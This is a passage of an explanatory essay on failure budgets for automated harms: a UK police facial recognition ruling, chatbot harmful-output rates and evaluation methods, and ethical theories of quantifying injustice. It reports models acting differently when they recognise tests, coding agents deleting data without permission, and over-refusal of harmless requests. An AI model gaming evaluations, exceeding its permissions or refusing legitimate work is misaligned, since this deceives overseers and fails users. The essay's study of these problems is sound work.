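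Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. The Met replaced its policy in September 2024 and later paid Thompson to settle the part of the claim about the old one. In the rest of the case, the claimants argued that the new policy gave officers so much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use the cameras that it breached the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly. They did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle.

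The High Court ruled for the Met on 21 April 2026. Its *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy limits the cameras to three situations: crime or missing-person hotspots, security operations, and places where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. The policy also sets rules for who may be on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each use. The judges concluded that these rules left no room for arbitrary decisions. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police because its policies didn't make clear whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could use the cameras.

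The judges did not decide whether the false alert rate was acceptable or fairly distributed. The claimants hadn't argued that the policy was disproportionate, or that the Met had breached its legal duty to consider equality. The judges considered concerns about discrimination, but on the evidence before them were not persuaded that these made the policy unlawful. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered.

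Holgate and Farbey also cited a principle from the South Wales case. The Court of Appeal had held that scanning someone who is neither on the watchlist nor stopped by officers has a negligible effect on that person's privacy, and that the effect carries no more weight when many others experience it too. This is hard to reconcile with a failure budget, which adds up harms across everyone affected. But the principle concerned people who were scanned and not stopped, so it doesn't settle how courts should count people like Thompson.

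Metropolitan Police commissioner Sir Mark Rowley said in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the judgment showed that "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning". His claim goes beyond the ruling, in which the judges said they were not concerned with the technology's merits. Someone could still challenge the Met over unequal false alerts, but they would probably need to know the ethnic mix of the people its cameras scan.

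## What rates of harmful output do chatbot developers report and accept?

OpenAI publishes several failure rates for ChatGPT without stating what rate would be too high. In July 2026, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from the new model would break the company's rules on harassment. OpenAI also forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content but released the model because it "meets our safety bar". Its other figures are scores on deliberately hard tests and estimates of how many users are in distress, which measure different things and can't be combined with these forecasts.

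### Hard tests and real use

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its safety tests. Many of the scores in OpenAI's cards come from conversations it selected because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI adopted these harder tests because newer models were passing nearly all of the easier ones. The harder tests show where a model still fails, but OpenAI warns that their error rates do not represent normal use.

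Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, compare the two kinds of rate. These are their results for GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026:

| Disallowed content | Failures on hard tests | Failures per 100,000 real replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
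| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The failure rate for harassment was more than 300 times as high on the hard tests as in real use. Sexual content violations were eight times as common as graphic violence violations in real use, although the tests showed a higher failure rate for graphic violence. GPT-5.4 passed every test on extremism but still produced extremism violations in real use.

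A model can improve on the tests while getting worse in practice. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the hard tests but rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 real replies. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the hard tests predicted the direction of only seven of those changes. OpenAI was still using these tests for launch decisions in June 2026, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

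Scores also depend on which models the testers designed their attacks to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model resisted 94.7% of a set of attacks that sought help with moderate violence, compared with 21.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI expected the older model to do badly because the attacks were designed to work on earlier models.

### Replaying old conversations

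To forecast failure rates in ordinary use, OpenAI has developed a method called deployment simulation. It works like this:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Another model, the grader, labels each reply for every kind of violation. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
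4. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

This also reduces the risk that a model will behave well only because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify which conversations were tests. It classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

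The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, but its estimates of the rates were rougher. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so the simulation would typically estimate a true rate of 10 per 100,000 as about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real results. They forecast 36.5 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 63.4. For replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot, they forecast 10.6 per 100,000, and the real rate was 32.1. The forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour the researchers tracked, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor.

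If OpenAI had set a limit of 50 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would have met it in the forecast but exceeded it in use. A developer who wants to enforce a budget before release would therefore need to leave a margin for error and measure the rate again afterwards.

Williams and colleagues sampled only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. People may well choose a temporary chat to discuss something shameful or dangerous, so the excluded conversations could have a different failure rate.

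The paper doesn't break its rates down by language or user group either, so the rate for one group could be much higher than those reported.

Rare harms are also hard to measure. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a billion replies, a failure just below that rate would happen almost 5,000 times, so the company still relies on hard tests and deliberate attacks to look for rare, severe failures. A model also assigns the labels, and its mistakes can distort low rates, as grading mistakes did with the benefits office's letters.

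Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation with public data. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The results from public data are too imprecise to enforce a strict limit but could reveal a very large breach.

### GPT-5.6 and the "safety bar"

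To forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content, OpenAI replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.5, excluding any with images or other media. It predicted about the same overall rate as for GPT-5.5, with two statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and unsafe replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

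OpenAI compared one simulation with another so that errors common to both would cancel out. To check the method, it also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2. But its significance test was lenient, because it used a cut-off of 10% instead of the usual 5% and did not correct for testing many categories. If none of ten categories had really changed, such a test could still show a change in about one of them on average.

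If the forecasts are right, every billion replies would include 86,000 harassment violations, and the increase in sexual content would add 200,000 violations. These figures cover everything the model writes, some of which other safeguards may stop from reaching users.

OpenAI accepted the increase, arguing that the rate remained low and the model's overall risk did not materially change. This could be reasonable, especially if unsafe replies about mental health became rarer at the same time. But outsiders can't check whether the model met the safety bar, because OpenAI gives no number for it. OpenAI could also use the same argument to justify another 40% rise in each later model.

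Past rates give some idea of what OpenAI has tolerated. Williams and colleagues measured 69 sexual content violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5, 53 for GPT-5.1, 89 for GPT-5.2 and 110 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI later forecast 70 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6, which is well within what it had already accepted if the forecast uses a similar measure. This budget is implicit, since the rates don't show that anyone at the company decided 110 was tolerable.

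The paper also reports 12.3 violations per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for sexual content involving minors, though some may be false alarms by the grader. Many people would want a far stricter limit for this than for other sexual content, but the paper sets no maximum for either.

OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities. For biological weapons, it lists a score of 31% on a virology troubleshooting test as one of its thresholds for "High" capability, a level at which it adds safeguards.

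### What the GPT-6 cards add

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the hard tests of harmful content. OpenAI again refers to its safety bar without giving a number. The card's section on harmful content has no forecast for ordinary chats.

The Astra forecast covers coding work inside OpenAI. In 54,218 replayed tasks, the company's monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. These results are useful evidence about coding agents, but they don't measure how often Astra harasses people or encourages their delusions.

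OpenAI published two updates in October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Their tables of contents list hard tests under model safety, but no forecast of harmful chat content.

Forecasts are much more useful if the developer later publishes the real rates. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its method too much since making them. It promised to make such checks a priority. GPT-5.6's forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies is also risky to compare with GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4, because the difference could reflect better behaviour, a change in method, or both.

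### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using the chatbot. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users when it published these estimates in October 2025, and it reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. For illustration only, the last column below shows the figures if the rates stayed the same.

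| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row. These figures describe users, not chatbot failures, and don't show whether ChatGPT helped them, harmed them or made no difference. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

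Growth on this scale is a problem for any budget that limits only a rate. If the share of users with signs of suicidal planning had fallen by a quarter while the user base grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion, the weekly number of such users would still have risen by 150,000. Similarly, a limit of 1 harmful reply per 100,000 permits 50% more harmful replies when use grows by 50%. A developer that expects rapid growth should therefore also limit the number of people harmed, or lower the permitted rate as the user base grows.

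### Why the figures can't be multiplied

OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader rated 91% of its replies as compliant with the company's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the compliance rate rose from 27% to 92%.

The two sets of figures can't be combined to estimate how many people the chatbot fails. Taking 9% of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning would give 108,000, but the 9% comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies. The failure rate in ordinary conversations with suicidal people is probably lower.

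The calculation also applies a rate per reply to a number of people. Someone in a crisis may get dozens of replies in a week. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a person who got 20 would have an 18% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply, so 108,000 isn't a reliable upper limit. A reply can also break a guideline without hurting anyone, for example by leaving out a recommended step.

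OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% in real use, but it gave neither the starting rate nor the final one. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. We can't estimate the number of people affected from this reduction, because we would need to know how many users in distress get at least one seriously unsafe reply.

Failure rates also depend on which replies are counted. Williams and colleagues found unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but most conversations have nothing to do with self-harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 50 in every 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If that share still held, and every failure was a reply to one of those messages, the chatbot would have failed in about 7% of its replies to them. The two figures come from different dates, models and measurements,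 so 7% isn't an estimate of the real rate. But a budget for this harm should count failures as a share of replies to people at risk, because the rate across all replies would fall if people used ChatGPT more for unrelated tasks, even if its replies to people at risk were no safer.

### When clinicians disagree

Experts do not always agree on what counts as a failure. OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental health situations agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from an older model, GPT-4o, in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide.

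That is good evidence of an improvement, because the same experts judged both models, but it is weaker evidence for any exact failure rate. If two clinicians disagree about roughly one reply in four, a model that fails 9% of a test by one group's standards could fail noticeably more or less by another's. Whether the model meets a 10% limit could then depend on which clinicians the developer hired to judge it.

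One solution is to apply the limit only to failures that nearly all clinicians recognise, such as giving a suicidal person instructions for self-harm, and to review disputed replies separately. That would make the count more reliable but miss subtler harms, such as warmth that gradually draws a lonely person away from friends. Another solution is to count a reply as a failure if any reviewer objects. This would catch more harm but encourage developers to make the chatbot overcautious.

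### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot that refused every request would never write anything harmful, but it would be useless. Refusing a harmless request can also be an ethical harm. A teenager who asks how to report sexual abuse needs an answer, and a chatbot that refuses because the question mentions sex and a minor fails someone in danger. A chatbot's refusals are discriminatory if it treats questions about one religion or ethnic group as suspicious.

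Developers need a separate limit on wrongful refusals, because the easiest way to meet a limit on harmful replies is to refuse more. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, resisted attacks much better than earlier models, but OpenAI cautions that the model may have scored well partly because it turns down more requests of every kind, harmless ones included.

Astra's results show why one overall figure isn't enough. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. But in an outside test of its biology safeguards by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the result was the opposite:

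| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

If 100 of 100,000 biology requests were harmful, then at the rates measured in the test, Astra's safeguards would stop about 17 more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol's but refuse about 3,700 more harmless ones. That is more than 200 extra wrongful refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. The real ratio could be very different, because harmful and harmless requests may be harder to tell apart in the test than in ordinary use, and nobody knows the true share of harmful requests.

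The exchange might well be worth it if the 17 requests could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to defend if they were requests for insults. A developer should therefore set both limits separately for each subject, and tell people whose harmless questions it refuses how to get an answer. OpenAI already does some of this in biology, where vetted organisations can get answers that its safeguards would otherwise block, although a student with no affiliated institution would still be refused.

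## Is it coherent to put a number on injustice?

An operator can coherently set a limit on how many injustices may happen before it has to act. That limit is much harder to defend as an amount of injustice the operator is entitled to commit. The main argument for numbers is that anyone who acts on uncertain evidence accepts some errors, whether or not they say how many. Critics object that rights are not quantities to trade, that no level of risk is acceptable in itself, that a rate does not show who suffers, and that some serious injustices are not errors at all.

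### The value judgement in every error rate

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered this.

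Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows how it enters even routine statistics. A researcher testing whether a chemical causes cancer can demand stronger evidence, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives, or accept weaker evidence, which does the reverse. Only a better experiment reduces both kinds of error. A researcher who uses the common 5% cut-off has therefore taken a position on which mistake is worse, even if 5% was only the software's default.

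The same is true of an AI system's decision threshold. The benefits office from the earlier example chose 90% because it considered a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a missed improper payment. A threshold of 50% would have treated the two as equally bad. Douglas stresses that values should play only an indirect role in such decisions. The harm of a false accusation is a reason to demand more evidence before accusing a claimant, but it is not evidence that she is honest.

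Some philosophers, including Ernan McMullin, have argued that scientists can leave these judgements to the people who use their results. Douglas answers that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, and that scientists make many choices about methods and data that decision-makers never see. McMullin's argument applies even less to an office whose software suspends payments automatically, because the office acts on the estimates rather than just reporting them. Even if a caseworker makes the final decision, someone chose which past claims to label as improper when training the software, and the caseworker probably doesn't know how they chose.

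All this shows that an operator has made a value judgement, but not that the judgement was good. Rudner wanted such judgements made explicit because people otherwise make them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

### Blackstone's ratio

Criminal courts have faced this problem for centuries. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula for decision thresholds implies that a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. A ratio of a hundred to one would raise the threshold to about 99%.

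Neither ratio eliminates wrongful convictions. If courts convicted 1,000 defendants who were each 95% likely to be guilty, about 50 of them would be innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that any criminal justice system risks imprisoning innocent people, and that a large enough one is almost certain to do so. Few people conclude from this risk that we should abolish criminal courts.

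Blackstone's ratio isn't a failure budget, because it doesn't cap the number of innocent people convicted. A country that convicts 1,000 innocent people and acquits 10,000 guilty ones has the same ratio of errors as a country that convicts one and acquits ten. But the ratio at least gives critics a definite figure to dispute.

Putting a number on an injustice can also lead to more radical criticism than a principle would. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a study of jailing people before trial because they might commit a crime. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The respondents considered even short periods in jail so bad that detention would be justified only for people with an extremely high risk of committing a serious crime.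 Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk score can identify such people. Respondents who have never been in jail may misjudge what it is like, but the study shows that putting a value on freedom doesn't have to make detention easier to justify.

### Can a large enough gain justify a wrong?

Suppose the benefits office saves so much money with its fraud screen that the government can build a hospital. If we only add up gains and losses, a big enough hospital could justify wrongly suspending almost any number of claimants. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, explains that on this approach a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another. The approach also makes no moral distinction between running a risk for your own benefit and imposing the same risk on someone else. The underlying complaint, which philosophers call the "separateness of persons", is that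 the hospital patients' gain does nothing for a claimant who couldn't pay her rent.

Treating some rights as absolute still requires a number once we apply those rights to risk. Nobody can live by a rule against ever risking a violation, since even driving a friend to the airport carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian. Defenders of absolute rights therefore often propose that an act is permissible only if its chance of violating a right is below some threshold, say 0.1%. Critics ask why it should be 0.1% and not 0.2%.

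Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a harder problem. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may shoot a would-be murderer but never an innocent person, and each skier might be innocent. Suppose we handle this uncertainty by allowing you to shoot someone only if the chance that they are innocent is below 10%. If each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so it seems you may not shoot both.

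The benefits office has the same problem on a larger scale. It may suspend any claim that is more than 90% likely to be improper, so over 1,400 suspensions it is practically certain to wrong somebody.

One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, is to apply the threshold to each person separately. The threshold then limits the risk to each skier, rather than the risk that at least one of them is innocent. Michael Huemer objects that this protects people in a strange way. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 per person, the office could expose 98,000 honest claimants to a risk just below the threshold and wrong nearly 98 of them. But it could not adopt a policy that exposed a single claimant to a risk of 1 in 500, even if nobody else was in any danger.

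In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to show that a threshold needn't be arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a match. Tarsney asks which option is more likely to reach each possible level of merit, where keeping a promise ranks highest and breaking one ranks lowest. If there is at least a 50% chance that you promised, painting is at least as likely as the match to reach every level, and more likely to reach some. This is no longer true below 50%, so the threshold in simple cases is 50%.

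The 50% figure from this derivation is far too lenient for serious wrongs. Tarsney accepts that a judge should worry about punishing someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and treats 50% as a minimum that other principles could raise. Courts and benefits offices need stricter figures, which still require some other justification.

Tarsney also replies to the problem of the skiers by assessing each choice separately. You make a separate choice about whether to shoot each skier, even if one bullet could hit both. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you face a single choice, and its total risk counts. Similarly, caseworkers who review claims make thousands of separate choices, while a director who approves software that suspends payments without review makes one choice that affects everyone. So even on Tarsney's view, the director has to consider the total number of people the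 software will wrong.

Many philosophers who believe in rights don't think those rights are absolute. According to threshold deontology, a right holds until respecting it would allow extreme harm. Suppose you may kill one innocent person only if that saves at least 1,000 others. With that threshold, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating a killing as 1,000 times as bad as a death you fail to prevent. A 1% risk of killing someone would then count as much as ten deaths, so you could run that risk to save more than ten people. The benefits office's nine-to-one weighting has the same structure but protects the innocent much less.

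Even an absolute right can fit into such a calculation. Suppose saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points in total, and killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. Then no number of lives saved could justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough people could justify a risk of up to 10% of killing one.

Some defenders of rights reject all such calculations because they ignore recklessness. If an office uses an untested screen and happens to flag no honest claimants, it has arguably still wronged them by risking their payments, even though a count of wrongful suspensions would be zero. This is a good reason to require testing regardless of the outcome, but it does not make the count useless. Together, these arguments show that a theory of rights needs numbers too, though under such a theory an operator cannot justify a higher limit just by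 pointing to larger savings for everyone else.

### Acceptable compared with what?

People accept or reject a risk as part of choosing between courses of action, so the acceptable risk depends on what else each option offers. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, gives the example of a driver who takes an extra risk to pass a slow car, or who waits until well after the bars close before driving home. Fischhoff therefore suggests avoiding the term "acceptable level of risk" and asking whether a technology is acceptable, given both its benefits and its risks.

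After a court case about vinyl chloride, a toxic industrial chemical, the US Environmental Protection Agency looked for a universal level of acceptable risk. It surveyed the risks that society faces and the standards that various institutions used, but could not identify any fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. It thought that acceptability might depend on factors such as whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily, whether they received compensation and what the alternatives were.

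Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers used to wrongly suspend 300 claimants a year, and the fraud screen wrongly suspends 98. That looks like a good reason to adopt the screen. If a supplier then offers a model that would wrongly suspend only 30, catch as much fraud and cost the same, 98 wrongful suspensions are no longer acceptable, although nothing about the old screen has changed. The office should also consider not screening at all, or checking claims by phone before suspending them.

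The same rate can also be acceptable for one person and not for another. Fischhoff compares a worker who chooses to live near a factory for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the factory arrived. A limit on risk at the factory's boundary applies equally to both, even though only the worker chose to live there. Most benefits claimants are more like the child, in that they have little choice about the risk they face.

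Fischhoff acknowledges that a fixed limit still has practical advantages. Engineers get a clear target, inspectors can check compliance without making a new ethical judgement each time, and the public can see how well it is protected without studying the technology. The best reply to the objection is therefore to derive the limit from a comparison of options and reconsider it when the options change. Fischhoff notes that British safety regulators use the word "tolerable" for risks that people accept only until a better trade-off becomes available. A budget could work the same way, with an expiry date and a duty to look for alternatives before renewing it.

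This also helps with a problem Narayanan takes from *The Science of Muddling Through*, a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued that officials can't rank values such as speed and accuracy in the abstract, because they discover what they care about by choosing between actual policies. An office might announce a limit of 1 in 10,000 and then find that meeting it means letting nearly all fraud through. It would do better to compare how several versions of the screen would affect claimants before setting the limit, but it should still set the limit before it sees the chosen version's results in use.

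### The same rate, spread or concentrated

A failure rate doesn't show whether everyone shares the risk or the same people suffer every time. Suppose a fraud screen covers 10,000 honest claimants and wrongly flags 100 of them each year. The savings raise every claimant's benefits by £50 a year, and each false flag does £2,000 of harm. The false positive rate is 1% whether the errors are random or always fall on the same 100 people, who do irregular shift work.

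| | Random errors | Concentrated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People wrongly flagged each year | 100 | 100 |
| Different people wrongly flagged over ten years | About 956 | 100 |
| Average yearly result for a shift worker | £30 gain | £1,950 loss |
| Average yearly result for anyone else | £30 gain | £50 gain |
| Total yearly gain | £300,000 | £300,000 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't distinguish the two versions. The people who gain from the concentrated version could fully compensate the shift workers and still be better off, and many economists treat that as enough even if the gainers never pay. Fischhoff objects that the losers may never hear this argument, let alone find it convincing, and may suspect that they will lose out again next time. Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Judged in advance,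 only the random version passes that test.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a person's right not to be exposed to risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson lets others override this right only when the risk belongs to an "equitable social system of risk-taking" that also benefits the person exposed. This is more flexible than Fischhoff's test because the advantage can come from the system as a whole. A claimant might gain nothing from the fraud screen itself but benefit from a welfare system that could not survive without some checks. Hansson's condition still rules out concentrating the harm on one group, because a system that always harms shift workers for everyone else's benefit isn't equitable.

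Frick (2015) uses contractualism to reach a similar result in *Contractualism and social risk*. Contractualists hold that a rule is right if nobody could reasonably reject it, and they usually refuse to let many small benefits outweigh one person's serious harm. That makes ordinary risks hard to justify. Letting people drive on residential streets, for example, gives most of us a small convenience but kills a few. Frick therefore judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand, not by what eventually happens to them. If errors are random, every claimant can expect to gain £30 a year and has no strong objection. If they are concentrated on shift workers, each of those workers can expect to lose £1,950, and their claim against the policy is far stronger than anyone else's claim to a £50 gain.

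Other contractualists think we should look at the outcomes. A claimant whom the random version wrongly flags has lost £1,950 so that others could gain £50, and telling her that she might have been lucky hardly justifies this. Taken strictly, though, this view would rule out residential driving and almost every other public activity. It would be better to use Frick's test to decide whether to run the screen, and to accept that we owe real compensation to everyone it harms.

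Frick's defence also depends on the errors being random, and an AI system's errors usually aren't. If a model wrongly flags a claimant because of her irregular hours, it will probably flag her again next year. Her risk is close to 100%, not 1%, although the office doesn't know it yet. Before an operator uses a low average rate to claim that everyone's prospects are good, it therefore has to search for patterns in the errors, including patterns that don't match any legally protected group, and check whether the same people keep suffering them.

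### Injustices that are not errors

Narayanan asks whether COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts, would have been just if journalists had found no racial gap in its false positive rate. Jailing people before trial for crimes they might commit is controversial because it arguably fails to treat them as responsible for their choices. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Equal error rates would not solve either problem, so Narayanan thinks it may be a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair. On this view, fairness is a property of the whole system of people and institutions that makes the decision.

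Hiring software is an even clearer example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists testing Retorio, a video interview tool, got much higher scores by digitally adding a bookshelf behind the applicant. A tool that ignored the applicants and chose at random would select the same share of every group, with the same false positive and false negative rates for each. It could pass a strict limit on disparity and still waste the time of applicants who had tried to do well. Narayanan considers such assessments demeaning, and notes that employers mostly use them for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres.

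Another gap concerns the right to challenge a decision. The Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021 over a scandal involving an automated system that accused people of welfare fraud. Narayanan uses it as an example of accusations based on flawed data with no opportunity to appeal. An operator could measure parts of this problem, such as the share of people who receive an explanation or how long an appeal takes, but those measurements would not settle whether the state should make such accusations by computer at all.

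Bambauer and Zarsky imagine a court choosing between three risk scores. Option A is fairly accurate but more likely to exaggerate the risk for Black and male defendants. Option B has no such bias but makes slightly more errors for every group. Option C is as accurate as A and as neutral as B, but needs more sensitive personal data. Whichever option the court picks, a critic can point to a way in which another would have been fairer.

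The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* criticised a lender's software for charging more to a graduate of a historically Black university. The underlying study compared three invented applicants, one from that university, one from New Mexico State University and one from New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that the universities also differ in their graduates' earnings, and that the *Blueprint* doesn't explain which disparities are unjustified. They accuse regulators of inviting such criticism by not setting priorities between kinds of fairness in advance. Where the law sets no priorities, they would accept a system whose developers made the trade-offs deliberately.

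Bambauer and Zarsky are right that a court that uses a score can't avoid ranking these values, and a stated limit is one way to make the ranking public. But the ranking doesn't settle whether the court should use a score at all. They usefully ask whether the answer would change if judges without a score made more mistakes, but they still take detention for granted. Narayanan's question should come first, because a practice that is unjust even when it works perfectly doesn't need a failure budget. Once a court has good reasons for the practice, it has to make the choice that Bambauer and Zarsky describe.

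Narayanan doesn't reject numbers altogether, and praises Stevenson and Mayson's survey for confronting a trade-off that most researchers avoid. But Narayanan warns that freedom is hard to value in cost-benefit analysis, which tends to leave out who bears the burden and can hide its authors' values behind technical language.

### Permission or trigger?

The benefits office's limit of 98 wrongful suspensions a year could be a permission or a trigger. If it is a permission, the office is entitled to make 98 mistakes, and the claimants affected have no complaint against it. If it is a trigger, the office wrongs each of those 98 claimants and owes them redress, and a 99th case means it must also stop using the screen.

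Software teams treat a failure budget as permission to fail up to a limit, which is reasonable when the failure is a slow web page. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* takes almost the opposite view of fairness metrics. It argues that they are at best diagnostics, which can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. Meta's housing ads illustrate the danger, because the company satisfied its constraint partly by showing ads to fewer people.

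The objection from rights loses most of its force when the office treats the limit as a trigger, because the office no longer claims that anyone's rights can be traded away. But the director who approves the screen still knows that it will probably wrong dozens of people. The office needs to show that screening is justified despite those errors, and the limit alone doesn't justify it.

A trigger also doesn't require an office to look for better options. An office that made 97 mistakes would stay below its limit even if a new model could have reduced them to 30, so it needs a separate duty to look for improvements, as under ALARP. Errors concentrated in one group or on the same people can also stay below an overall trigger for years, so the office needs further triggers for each group and for anyone it wrongly flags more than once.

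Narayanan's objection still holds almost entirely. A trigger based on error rates would never go off for an accurate and even-handed system that jailed people for crimes they had not yet committed. It could go off only if people had decided beforehand to count the detention itself as a harm.

### Where a number makes sense

Whether a number is appropriate depends on why the harm happens. The table applies four of the views above to three kinds of case.

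| View | Unavoidable errors in a justified practice | Disparities the operator could remove | Deliberate or prohibited acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding up gains and losses | A permission, if total gains are larger | A permission, if removal costs more than it is worth | In principle, a large enough gain could justify them |
| Rights with a probability threshold | A cap on the risk of violating a right | The same cap, with costs and benefits deciding below it | No permissible rate |
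| Each person's prospects (Hansson and Frick) | A permission, if the risk is fairly shared and everyone can expect to gain | A trigger only | No permissible rate |
| Narayanan | A diagnostic, once the practice itself is justified | A diagnostic that should lead to wider reform | No permissible rate |

Unavoidable errors are the easiest case. A hospital that screens for cancer will miss some tumours however careful it is, and the women it screens can expect to benefit. All four views allow a number here, though they differ on what it means. Treating the number as a trigger for investigation is the safest choice, because even someone who accepts that it permits some misses can agree that the hospital should investigate when misses become more common.

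An office can use a number to measure an avoidable disparity and set a deadline for fixing it, but should not use the number to excuse delay. If a fraud screen wrongly flags shift workers because of a fault that an engineer could fix in a week, a limit of 5 in 1,000 is not a good reason to wait. The hard cases are those where a fix is possible but very expensive. Only the first view gives a straightforward answer to these, and it does so by assigning the shift workers' treatment a value they never agreed to.

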